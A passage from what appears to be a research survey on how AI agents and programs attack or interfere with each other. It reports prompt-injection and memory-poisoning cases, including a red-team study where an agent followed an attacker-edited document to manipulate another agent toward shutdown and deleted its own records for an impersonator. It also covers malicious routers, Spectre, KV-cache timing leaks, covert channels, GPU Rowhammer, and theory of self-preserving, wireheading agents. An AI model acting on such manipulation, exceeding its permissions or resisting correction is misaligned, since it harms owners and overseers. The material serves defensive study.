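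A human started the attack, and neither agent set out to free the other. Rehberger finds it plausible that agents will eventually collaborate in this way for malicious ends. His demonstration shows that the technique works, but does not test whether agents would use it on their own. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, experimented with the same technique before learning of Rehberger's work, and found that it still worked even as agents got better at protecting their own settings.

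### The constitution with holidays

An attacker can change an agent's instructions without write access to its files if the agent takes those instructions from a document that the attacker can edit. *Agents of Chaos*, which Manheim co-wrote, describes such a case. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to mislead or break six agents that had email accounts and persistent storage and could run commands on their own virtual machines. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source system that stores an agent's personality, instructions and memory in text files. OpenClaw puts the instruction files into the language model's input on every turn, and the agent can edit them.

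A researcher who did not own the agent Ash suggested that they write a constitution together for managing the group's chat server. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on GitHub, where the researcher could still edit it. The researcher then added "holidays" with special rules, including "Agents' Security Test Day", when Ash was to try to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher asked Ash what day it was and told it to check the constitution, Ash sent another agent, Flux, a manipulative email to try to get it to shut down. The researcher also added a table of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server when asked to enforce it. Ash also shared the link with another agent, Jarvis, without being asked.

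A human researcher therefore started each change, and could make it in the shared document without touching Ash's memory. The link Ash had saved stayed the same while the rules in the document changed. *Agents of Chaos* partly blames Ash's inability to detect that someone was updating its rules. If Ash had saved a copy of the text it agreed to, it could have compared that copy with the current version and found the edits, but not whether the person making them had the right to.

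In another case, a researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner, Chris. Ash detected this in the channel where they had been talking, because the account's ID number had not changed. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the false name, Ash accepted the researcher as Chris. It then followed instructions to delete all of its persistent text files, including its memory and its record of interactions with people, and to give someone else administrative access. Blocking other users from writing to these files would not have prevented the deletion, because Ash itself had permission to write to them. The deletion also removed records that could have helped Ash notice that something was wrong.

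Jarvis, which shared storage with the email server, refused a similar request. A researcher repeatedly tried to persuade it to correct a bank account number by editing the server's stored messages directly, but Jarvis used only the email program's proper interface. *Agents of Chaos* warns against drawing strong conclusions from such refusals. Several researchers had failed to impersonate an owner before one found the private-channel trick.

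### Memories that last into the next session

An attacker who changes an agent's stored text can affect its behavior in later sessions. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes a two-step attack on OpenClaw in which the attacker gets harmful content into the agent's persistent files during one session and triggers a harmful action in a later one. OpenClaw agents update these files to adapt to their users, so making the files read-only would remove that ability.

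How an agent uses its memory affects how vulnerable it is. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared OpenClaw with another agent, Hermes. In both, an instruction stored in one session could influence the next without further work by the attacker, but Hermes was substantially more vulnerable. Hermes copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned memory returns automatically, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent searches for them. This suggests a trade-off, because saving and recalling memories freely also helps agents with long tasks. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark that follows poisoned memories over many sessions, also found that attackers' success varied widely between memory systems.

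The victim faces a difficulty similar to V's after O adds the bonus. To check whether an instruction was genuine, the agent would look in its memory, where the attacker put the instruction. A record of each memory's source would help if the agent could not edit that record.

### Changing the answer on its way out

All of these attacks change what an agent bases its decisions on. In Manheim's second model, output interception, the attacker instead changes a decision after the agent has made it, as O did by rewriting V's order. Many language-model agents have a component that could do this. The language model usually runs on a provider's computers, and the agent's software sends it requests and carries out the commands it returns. Developers often connect the two through a *router*, a service that gives access to several providers through one account and can switch between them.

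*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router necessarily handles the whole exchange in readable form, including every command and its result. A malicious router could, for example, change the name of a software package that the model asks to install. The agent's software would then install the wrong package with all of the developer's permissions, even though neither the software nor the model had malfunctioned. The software cannot tell whether the response it received is exactly what the provider sent. The model might notice later if the command's results did not match its request, but those results pass through the same router, which could alter them too.

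Some evidence suggests that people have built such routers for real use. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) credits Luo and colleagues with demonstrating that an intermediary can rewrite a model's response before an agent acts on it. It also reports that Liu and colleagues found malicious routers "in the wild" that can manipulate commands or steal secrets. Unlike the chess games, planted files and red-team exercises, these routers were not set up by researchers. The finding does not establish how often the routers have changed commands or how much harm they have caused. Their operators are people with access to a shared service, so it is evidence of human attackers using this route, not of AI agents choosing it.

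## Leaks and faults through shared hardware

A malicious router can change an agent's commands because they pass through it, but two programs on one computer can affect each other even if neither handles the other's data. Every computation takes time, draws power and moves data between parts of the machine, and none of this appears in the program's source code. For example, Grudger's code raises a count from 0 to 1 after a defection, but it doesn't specify how many nanoseconds the change takes or which nearby memory cells lose a little charge meanwhile. Another program may be able to measure such effects and can cause some of them deliberately.

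Operating systems protect programs from each other mainly by controlling which memory addresses each may read and write. A program can stay within these limits and still use physical effects of the shared hardware to read or change another program's data.

### Timing a neighbour's memory use

A processor may wait several hundred cycles for a value from main memory. To avoid this, it keeps copies of recently used data in a *cache*, a smaller and faster memory. The cache holds data in blocks called lines, usually of 64 or 128 bytes. Programs on the same processor often share a cache, so the data that one program loads can change how quickly another gets its data. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) explains how an attacker can measure this change.

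Suppose programs A and B use the same library of strategies, and the operating system keeps one copy for both. The library's retaliation routine fits in one cache line. A can read the library but not B's memory, and its goal is to detect whether B has started to retaliate.

1. A removes the routine's line from the cache, which leaves only the copy in main memory.
2. A waits while B chooses its move.
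3. A reads the line and times the read.
4. A fast read means that the line is back in the cache, so B has probably used the routine. A slow read means that B probably has not.

A learns which line B used, but not what B did with it. This can reveal part of a secret if the secret determines which address B reads. For example, B might use a secret byte to index a table of 256 one-byte entries. With 64-byte lines, the table can fill exactly four lines, so knowing the line gives A two of the secret's eight bits. Some measurements will be wrong, for instance because a third program used the same line, but A can repeat them.

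The measurement also delays B slightly. B makes the same move, but it first has to fetch the routine from main memory because A removed the line. Goguen and Meseguer's test would detect both the leak and the delay if the modeller included timing.

### Recovering a key from running times

An attacker who doesn't share a cache with the victim can still learn from how long the victim takes to respond. Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed how to find a secret encryption key this way.

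Several encryption systems raise a number *y*, which an eavesdropper can see, to a secret power *x* and keep the remainder after dividing by a public number. A simple program for this goes through the binary digits of *x* one at a time. At each digit it squares a running result, first multiplying it by *y* if the digit is 1. The time for each multiplication depends slightly on the numbers involved, and an attacker who knows the program's design can work out how long each one should take.

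The attacker records many values of *y* and the victim's total time for each. They guess the first digit, calculate how long that step would have taken for every *y*, and subtract these times from the totals. The remaining times vary less if the guess is correct, because the subtraction removes one source of variation, and more if it is wrong, because the subtracted numbers are unrelated to the victim's work. The attacker keeps the better guess and reuses the recordings for the next digit.

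The difference in variance between a correct guess and a wrong one is small. Kocher tested software with 127 steps left to guess, each covering two digits. If each step contributes one unit of variance, a correct first guess reduces the total from 127 to 126, while a wrong one raises it to 128. Kocher calculated that with 250 timings, the correct guess would give the lower variance about 84 percent of the time. In his test it did so in 2,168 of 2,450 trials, or 88.5 percent. After a wrong guess, no later guess reduces the variance, so the attacker can notice the mistake and go back to fix it.

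The method requires fairly accurate timings and a victim that uses the same key every time. Adding random delays makes the attacker collect more timings but doesn't remove the leak. Kocher's attack can recover the whole key from a program that has no bug and always gives correct answers, though he remarked that one might expect running time to reveal only something minor, such as how many of the key's digits are 1. The same approach could work against B if B repeatedly uses a secret rule and A knows enough about B's design to predict how long each candidate rule would take.

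### What discarded work leaves behind

A program's text also doesn't show the work that the processor does and then discards. When a program reaches a decision that depends on a value still on its way from memory, the processor predicts the outcome from past decisions and carries on without waiting. This is called *speculative execution*. If the prediction is wrong, the processor restores its registers to their earlier state and discards the results. Designers assumed that this made wrong predictions harmless.

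Kocher and colleagues found that the restoration is incomplete, because data loaded during the discarded work stays in the cache. They named the resulting attacks Spectre. In one version, the victim has a routine that takes a position from the attacker, checks that it lies within a list, and only then reads the entry there. The routine uses that value to choose an entry in a second table.

1. The attacker calls the routine repeatedly with valid positions, until the processor predicts that the check will succeed.
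2. The attacker supplies a position beyond the end of the list, where a secret byte is stored, at a time when the list's length is not in the cache.
3. While the length is on its way from main memory, the processor reads the secret byte and loads the table entry that corresponds to it.
4. The length arrives and the check fails, so the processor discards the work.
5. The attacker finds out which part of the table is now in the cache, for example by timing reads, and this reveals the secret byte.

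The victim's program contains the right check in the right place, and its registers and memory end up as its author intended. Dullien's proof about the flat-array server would not rule out this attack, because his model covers only the contents of registers and memory, and the leak is in another part of the machine. In that model, the victim never enters a weird state.

Kocher and colleagues read the whole memory of a victim program that they had written for the purpose. They also wrote JavaScript code, which any web page can contain, that read data from the browser process running it. The attack worked on Intel and AMD processors and on phone chips with ARM designs. It requires the victim to contain a suitable sequence of instructions, and it can reach only data that the victim itself could read.

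The published description of a processor's instructions specifies the result of each instruction, but not which traces it may leave in the cache. Kocher and colleagues argue that a sound repair needs new processor designs and a revised description that covers these traces, so that hardware designers and programmers can rely on the same rules.

### Language models on shared servers

An AI agent's prompt may contain its goals, its user's private data and its instructions for dealing with other agents. In the games that Roth and colleagues designed, some models read their opponent's prompt from a planted file. On a shared server, timing can reveal parts of a prompt even without access to a file that contains it.

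Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For every new token, a model uses intermediate results from all the earlier ones, and the server stores these in a *KV cache* (for "key" and "value", the two kinds of result). If a new prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the server can reuse the stored results for the shared part and start answering sooner. If the server reuses results across customers, one customer can test a guess about another's prompt by sending the guess and timing the reply.

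If the server reuses results for each matching token separately, the danger is that an attacker can guess a prompt one token at a time. Suppose a prompt contains 10 unknown tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000. Guessing all 10 at once could take 50,000<sup>10</sup> attempts. Confirming the first token, then the second, and so on takes at most 500,000 attempts, and far fewer if the attacker tries likely words first.

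*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) credits Song and colleagues with the first attack of this kind, in 2024. Using vLLM, a program for running language models, they reconstructed tokens from the time a server took to begin its answer. Zheng and colleagues later recovered prompts that follow a template, one field at a time. *Mirage* (2026) describes another attack, PromptPeek, which tests possible continuations of a prompt. *Mirage* also cites an audit of commercial services in which timing showed when a provider was reusing stored results. The audit is evidence that outsiders can detect reuse in these services, although doing so is much easier than recovering a stranger's prompt.

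Success also depends on how busy the server is, because other customers' requests affect the timing. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) examines servers where competition for resources makes the timing signal unreliable. A demonstration on a quiet server may therefore overstate the danger on a busy one. Providers can give each customer a separate cache, but they must then recompute text that many customers share.

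Someone who never uses the server can still learn about a conversation by watching its encrypted traffic. Many services send an answer in small pieces while the model is still writing it. Encryption hides the words, but not the size of each packet or when it was sent. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) used these patterns to identify what users were asking about. It tested 28 models from major providers and often scored above 98 percent on a measure that rewards finding the target conversations without raising false alarms.

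They also looked at a harder case, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on a sensitive topic such as money laundering. For many models, they could find 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms. If this held at a larger scale, an observer watching a million unrelated conversations and 100 about money laundering would identify between 5 and 20 of the 100 and accuse nobody else. Avoiding false alarms matters because a method that wrongly flagged one unrelated conversation in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false accusations, ten times the number of real targets.

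The attack reveals the topic but not the words, and the attacker must be able to watch the network traffic. McDonald and Bar Or tried three defences, each of which weakened the attack without stopping it completely.

*Mirage* mentions a further leak from *speculative decoding*, in which a server drafts several tokens using little compute and then has the full model check them. Answers come faster when more of the drafted tokens are right, so their timing depends on how predictable the text was. As in Spectre, an optimization that should affect only speed leaks information about the data.

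### Sending messages through side effects

B leaks its secret by accident when A times its memory use. B could also produce the same effects on purpose to tell A something, which would make the cache a covert channel. Spectre lies between these cases, because the attacker makes the victim send information unintentionally.

Lampson described several such channels in 1973, using the example of a service program that handles a customer's private data and might pass it to the program's owner. The program could encode a few bits in the customer's bill. A less obvious method, which Lampson credits to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, uses file locks. Suppose a system prevents a program from opening a file that another program already has open. The service opens a file to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0. The owner's program tries to open the same file, and an error means 1. Two more files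 serve as signals for "I have sent a bit" and "I have received it", so the two programs can keep in step. They can send any amount of data this way without writing to any of the files.

Lampson's last example, also due to Fraser, uses the service's effect on the speed of the whole system. The service sends bits by alternating between heavy calculation and reading or writing files, and the owner's program receives them by measuring changes in its own speed. Other programs also affect the speed, so the receiver will misread some bits. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can still get the message through as long as the service has some effect on the speed, however small.

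Information theory gives the rate. Suppose the service sends 1,000 symbols a second, each a 0 or a 1, and the receiver misreads each with probability *p*, independently of the others. This is a *binary symmetric channel*, and its capacity in bits per second is

$$C = 1000\,\bigl(1-h(p)\bigr),\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The function *h* measures uncertainty in bits, as in the calculation of infiltration. With 11 percent errors, *h*(0.11) is almost exactly 0.5, so the channel carries about 500 bits a second. This is less than the 890 symbols that arrive correctly each second because the receiver doesn't know which ones they are. The sender has to use about half of the channel for redundancy that lets the receiver find and correct the errors.

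| Symbols misread | Capacity (bits per second) | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.26 seconds |
| 11% | 500 | 0.51 seconds |
| 40% | 29 | 9 seconds |
| 49% | 0.29 | 15 minutes |
| 50% | 0 | never |

Even with a 49 percent error rate, which is barely better than guessing, the receiver can obtain an encryption key in 15 minutes. These figures assume the maximum possible transmission rate, which real codes only approach. Transmission on a real computer is also harder because errors tend to come in bursts and the two programs must agree on when each symbol starts.

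Some forms of cooperation need very little capacity. In a tournament whose rules allow no messages, two programs by the same author might need only a few bits to recognise each other. They could then cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, and the organiser would see only ordinary moves.

According to the evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in July 2026 through a shared service for installing software, even though the agents were supposed to be isolated.

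### Changing memory by reading next to it

A program can also use physical effects to change its neighbour's data. Computers keep most of their working data in DRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells form rows, and the chip has to activate a whole row to read anything in it. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second.

Activating a row also makes the cells in adjacent rows lose charge slightly faster. A single activation is harmless, but if a program activates the same row often enough before the next refresh, a nearby cell may lose so much charge that its bit changes. This is called *Rowhammer*. Access rules don't prevent it because the attacker only reads memory it is allowed to read.

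The number of row activations needed to flip a bit has fallen as memory has developed. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which it dropped from 139,000 for an older type of memory to 10,000 for its successor, and to 4,800 for a low-power version. Manufacturers have added circuits that detect frequently activated rows and refresh their neighbours early, but these circuits can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have repeatedly bypassed them.

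Lin and colleagues demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most neural networks. They attacked NVIDIA's A6000, a workstation model that cloud companies also rent out. They could flip eight bits in the four sections of memory they tested, very few for a card with 48 gigabytes, but flipping one well-placed bit was enough to ruin a neural network.

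The tested networks stored each of their *weights*, the numbers that make up a network, in 16 bits. Five of those bits form an exponent that sets the number's scale. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. The effect then carries through the later calculations and outweighs everything else.

Lin and colleagues attacked five networks that classify photographs. They made 50 attempts with each usable bit, hitting a different weight each time, and reported the worst result:

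| Bit that flipped | Accuracy of ResNet50 before | Accuracy of ResNet50 after |
|---|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit (first location) | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| Highest exponent bit (second location) | 80.26% | 0.02% |
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 80.26% | 80.24% |
| A higher bit of the fraction | 80.26% | 80.24% |

The networks choose among 1,000 categories, so picking at random would score 0.1 percent. The other four networks did just as badly after an exponent flip. An attacker wouldn't need all 50 attempts, because with the first exponent bit, the networks had on average lost more than 99 percent of their accuracy after eight attempts. Flipping the fraction bits had little effect, since even the higher of the two changes a weight by at most about 6 percent.

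This result depended on the attacker and the victim taking turns on one GPU and having data in the same section of its memory. The attacker also had to know which cells were weak and be able to get the victim's weights stored there. The card's error correction had to be off, as it is by default because it uses memory and slows some programs. Lin and colleagues found no flips on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080. They also found no damaging flip for networks with 32-bit weights, although they thought a longer search would probably find one.

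Dullien's flat-array server survived a flipped bit because it never used stored numbers as addresses. The photograph classifiers don't use their weights as addresses either, but an error in one weight can affect nearly every answer. A player whose network was damaged as crudely as in this test would start to play nonsense, which might help an opponent but would also be obvious. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work on ordinary processors in which bit flips planted backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when an attacker supplies a trigger. They also note that the values in neighbouring cells affect how easily a bit flips. An attacker could therefore also use Rowhammer to infer what its neighbour has stored, by watching for flips in its own memory.

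Error correction looked like an adequate defence while flips were rare. It can repair one wrong bit in a small block of data and detect two, but three may look like a different, repairable error. The chip then "corrects" the data to the wrong value without reporting a problem. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced far more flips by concentrating activations on the rows next to the target. They got between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards, compared with 16 in the earlier attack. The flips left 387 blocks with two wrong bits and two blocks with three.

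With error correction on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each one stops every program on the card until someone resets it, so an attacker that causes one also stops itself. *GPUThor* demonstrates such crashes and an attack that takes control of the machine despite error correction. The second attack works partly because the card takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down after it detects an error, and programs can use the corrupted data in the meantime. These results undermine error correction, which NVIDIA recommended as a defence against GPU Rowhammer, but they cover only one generation of workstation cards and don't measure the effect on neural networks.

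### Circuits that used stray effects

Researchers developed these attacks from theories of how caches, predictors or memory cells behave, and often spent a long time uncovering undocumented details. Trial and error on real hardware can find a physical route without any theory.

Thompson reported an example in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* in 1996. He used a chip made of small cells that software can rewire, and tried to evolve a circuit that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. The circuit had 100 cells and no clock, and each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

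Thompson started with 50 random designs, each a string of 1,800 bits that set the cells' functions and connections. A computer loaded each design onto the chip, fed it both tones and measured how much its output differed between them. It then combined and mutated the better designs to make the next generation. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked perfectly, producing a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other. The experiment took two to three weeks.

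Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced every path that could carry a signal to the output and found that about half of the circuit had no such path. Next he held cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change only if the circuit still worked. The circuit needed 32 of the cells, including some with no path to the output. Holding one of these constant severely damaged the circuit's performance, although the value it computed was not sent anywhere.

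These cells must have affected their neighbours by some means other than the chip's signal wires. Thompson suggested the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which. Anyone who tested the circuit diagram for noninterference would have wrongly concluded that the unconnected cells could not affect the output.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a case from 2002 in which the stray effect came from other computers. Layzell was evolving circuits from ten transistors to *oscillate*, or produce a regular wave, at 25 kilohertz. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits also scored well but did not oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio signals from PCs elsewhere in the laboratory, with the tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. These circuits scored well because the scoring rule rewarded any strong signal,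 whatever its source, and the radio signals were steady enough during the two-thousandths of a second in which the test measured them.

Other circuits depended on equipment around them. Some stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, because their current flowed to earth through it. Some stopped oscillating when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Layzell also simulated the working oscillators, including all the stray electrical effects he expected, but the simulated versions did not oscillate.

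Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide in advance which influences the simulated circuit can respond to. The same argument applies to models of agents, because the modeler also lists the possible inputs in advance.

None of these circuits had a goal or an opponent. The radio used the PCs' emissions as a ready-made wave and extracted no information about the work they were doing. The experiments therefore support only the claim that selection for one result can make a device depend on a neighbour through a route its designers never considered. Such routes may also be too fragile for an attacker to rely on. When Thompson moved his best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent, and the population needed another 100 generations to perform perfectly there.

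## Agents that run inside something that can read and rewrite them

A host carries out every step of another agent's computation, so it can read the agent's program, edit its memory or run a different program in its place. It can do this without the physical side effects that attacks through shared hardware depend on.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring developed a theory of agents whose environment can read and rewrite them in 2011 and 2012. They started from idealised learners like AIXI and at first let the environment only read the agent's code. Later they let it rewrite the code or alter the agent's memory, and in the final version the environment did all of the agent's computing.

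### Agents that can lose their own program

Even a dualistic agent can foresee some threats to itself. In MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau gives the example of an anvil falling on a robot. If the robot's sensors and limbs are part of the environment, the agent can predict that losing them will end its rewards. The standard framework works well as long as nothing can damage the "brain" that makes the prediction.

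In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau store the agent's code in the environment, although an infinitely fast outside computer still runs it. At each step the agent outputs an action and a proposal for its own next program. The environment returns an observation and the program that will run next, which may not be the one the agent proposed.

They also give the agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its observations before it receives them. An agent that maximises reward can use the box to give itself the highest reward, 1, at every step. Suppose it believes with probability *P* that the box exists, and expects an average reward of *r* without using it. Trying the box is worth at least *P* per step. Ignoring it is worth *r* if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, or *Pr* + (1 − *P*) overall. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest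 when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

With *r* = 0.5, it has to be more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

An agent that can supply its own reward can lose little except its program. Ring and Orseau compare it with a "survival agent", whose only goal is to keep its original code. In the case they analyse, the environment can replace the program only with a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the reward from the box to 0. The best reward-maximiser then receives 1 when its code is intact and 0 otherwise, so it behaves exactly like the survival agent.

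This could affect other agents nearby. Ring and Orseau suggest that a similar agent with a fixed goal might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, and that it could reach one by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. A survival agent can also stop learning. If it believes that some action makes the environment delete its code for a step, it may never try that action again, and so never find out whether the danger has passed.

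Of the agents Ring and Orseau study, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box, because observations it has made up teach it nothing. They conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But their argument concerns whether the agent pursues the goal its designers gave it, and an agent could do that while being dangerous to others. They present most of their results as "statements" backed by informal arguments, and the exact match with the survival agent holds only for the simple case with two possible programs.

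An agent may also have reason to change its own code. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes offering an agent more reward than it could get any other way if it makes itself able to take only a default action afterwards. A utility-maximiser would accept, and would do very badly if it was wrong about the offer. Everitt (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, concludes that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a change and judges the future by its current utility function. The purchasing agent V, judging this way, would refuse a 9-point bonus for supplier Z, but a host can add the bonus without V's agreement.

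Some agents would not defend their code. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) represents death as missing probability. If the probabilities of all possible next percepts add up to 0.9, the other 0.1 is the chance that the agent never receives another percept. A dead agent's reward counts as 0, so an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 avoids death, while one whose rewards lie between −1 and 0 seeks it, even if both rank everything else the same way. Surviving a risk of death also makes a Bayesian agent more confident that its environment is safe, which could benefit a host that waits before it interferes.

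### An environment that produces the next agent

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the outside computer as well. Their agent is a block of bits, and the environment turns each version of the block into the next. They define the value of the versions so far as

$$V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

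and the best agent as

$$\pi^{*} := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde{l}}} V(\pi_1)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π<sub>*t*</sub> is everything in the agent's block of memory at step *t*, including its program and its data. π<sub><*t*</sub> is the sequence of earlier versions, and Π is the set of possible versions.
- ρ(π<sub>*t*</sub> | π<sub><*t*</sub>) is the probability that the environment produces this version after the earlier ones.
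- *u* is a utility function that scores the sequence so far between 0 and 1.
- γ<sub>*t*</sub> is the weight of step *t*. The weights for all steps add up to 1, which keeps the total value finite.
- The *V* inside the brackets is the value of everything that happens later.
- *l̃* is the greatest length, in bits, that the designers allow for the first version.

This formula has a single maximum, over possible first versions of the agent, whereas AIXI's has one for every future step. The designers take that maximum before anything runs, and from then on the environment does all the computing. The formula has no separate terms for actions and observations, because both are changes to bits. Interference needs no separate term either. If a host overwrites the agent at step 50, then π<sub>50</sub> is the overwritten version, and ρ gives the probability of that change.

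Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells with a "heart", a pattern that moving patterns called gliders can destroy. Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. To put numbers on this, suppose the heart survives each step with probability *s*, and the weights are 1/2 for the next step, 1/4 for the one after, and so on. The value is then

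$$\frac{s}{2}+\frac{s^2}{4}+\frac{s^3}{8}+\cdots=\frac{s}{2-s}$$

An undefended heart with *s* = 0.5 is worth 0.33. A program that raises *s* to 0.9, whether by building a wall or dodging gliders, is worth 0.82. The utility function doesn't have to appear anywhere in the agent's code.

Some critics thought this framework too general, because it drops the inputs and outputs that seem essential to an agent. Orseau replied that an AI that copied itself onto many computers would have no obvious single boundary either. In the formula, the boundary can disappear after the first step, since the heart may move out of its original square and π<sub>*t*</sub> covers only part of the world. Critch's measure requires a modeller to say which parts of the world belong to the agent, whereas here the modeller decides which parts the utility function will score.

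An environment that contains the agents' code can also treat two agents differently even if they act alike, which a dualistic environment cannot do because it receives only their actions. Orseau and Ring note that for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. It only has to compare the agent's code with a stored copy. No reward-maximiser can therefore do as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments.

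### Memories that an agent cannot check

A host that can edit an agent's memory can control the agent without changing its code. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, ask whether even an agent with unlimited computing power could detect this.

An agent can sometimes tell that its recorded history is false. If it is deterministic, meaning it always acts the same way on the same information, it can work out what it would have done at each point in that history. Suppose B plays Grudger and its record shows that A defected in round 2 and B cooperated in round 3. Grudger always defects once its opponent has defected, so the record must be false.

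But the host can make changes that pass this check. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that lets the record grow for a number of steps, deletes the later half of them, and changes the last remaining observation. The agent's recorded actions all came before the false observation, so none of them contradicts it. The environment can repeat this forever, and the number of changes grows in proportion to time. In the tournament, a host could change A's defection to a cooperation before B responds, and B's record would still fit Grudger's rule.

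A reliable clock would reveal the deletions, because the record would be too short. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment could still give some agents with a clock an unlimited number of false memories. An agent that maximises reward, or one that tries to predict its observations, may eventually settle into predictable behaviour. The environment can then write a complete false history that includes the actions the agent would have taken. They argue that nobody can keep predicting a knowledge-seeking agent, so an environment could deceive it only a finite number of times. But they acknowledge that they have not ruled out an environment that turns one plausible history into another by some simple transformation, without predicting the agent at all.

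Encrypting the record doesn't work in every case, because the memory belongs to the environment, and some environments give the agent no way to choose what its memory will contain. If the host can also change the agent's code, even the basic check fails, because the agent can't assume that its earlier self followed the same rule.

### Why a coin can beat a fixed rule

Suppose an environment predicts which of two actions an agent will take, and gives a reward of 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the environment can run a copy of a deterministic agent, it always predicts correctly and the agent gets nothing. An agent that flips a fair coin to choose gets 1/2 on average.

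Orseau and Ring prove a similar result for an environment that doesn't need to predict anything. It repeatedly gives the agent the same memory and records the agent's action at the second step. From then on, it gives a reward of 1 only if the agent takes a different action. A deterministic agent with the same memory always takes the same action, so it never gets any reward. With two possible actions, the coin-flipper again gets an average reward of 1/2. AIXI is deterministic, and in the dualistic setting it never needs to randomise to be optimal.

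The coin should be fair if the environment knows its bias. An agent that picks one action with probability *p* earns only

$$\min(p,\,1-p)$$

against a predictor that knows *p*, because the predictor bets on the likelier action. At *p* = 0.9 the agent earns 0.1.

Orseau and Ring assume that no deterministic algorithm computes the agent's choices. But ordinary programs often use a deterministic algorithm to generate "random" numbers from a stored starting value called a seed. A host that reads the seed can predict every flip, and the agent's earnings fall back to 0. A host that can return the agent to an earlier state doesn't need the seed. It can rerun the flip until it gets the result it wants, which takes two attempts on average. Randomising therefore protects an agent from a host that can read its program, but not from one that also controls its source of randomness or can rewind it.

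In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) also treats predictability to other agents as a problem for embedded AI. He proposes avoiding it with agents that model themselves.

### What the theory leaves out

The environment in these papers has no goals. Orseau and Ring say in one sentence that their picture extends easily to several agents, but do not develop the idea. The formula can describe a host that reacts to its guest, if the modeller supplies the probability of each reaction. But it has no term for the host's goals, so it cannot explain when interfering would benefit the host or how the two agents would adapt to each other.

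Agents that reason about their own future versions can also fail. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) introduces work by Fallenstein and Soares on self-modifying agents in Orseau and Ring's framework. They show that in one model based on formal logic, an agent that naively trusts its future versions can put off an important task forever, because each version may leave the task to the next.

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give a condition under which the dualistic picture is still accurate for an embedded agent. They study environments in which each part changes according to its immediate surroundings, such as Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton where a cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours. They prove that an embedded agent is equivalent to one with ordinary observations and actions if its inputs are exactly the parts of the world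 that can affect its internal state.

This condition is hard to meet. Suppose an agent's internal state fills a square of 10 by 10 cells in the Game of Life. The 44 cells around the square can affect it within one step, and 96 cells can within two. The result applies only if the agent's inputs include all the relevant cells. If the designer treats only one side of the square as the input, a glider that arrives from another side changes the agent's state without passing through the input side. Lewandowski and colleagues study agents that must keep learning and don't consider attackers.

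Wyeth and Hutter analyse "joint AIXI", which predicts actions and percepts as a single sequence. Its hypotheses can therefore describe some other process taking over the agent's outputs, which AIXI's hypotheses cannot do. But joint AIXI can fail at very easy predictions. In an environment where each percept repeats the latest action, for at least one sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match. AIXI's predictor does learn this rule.

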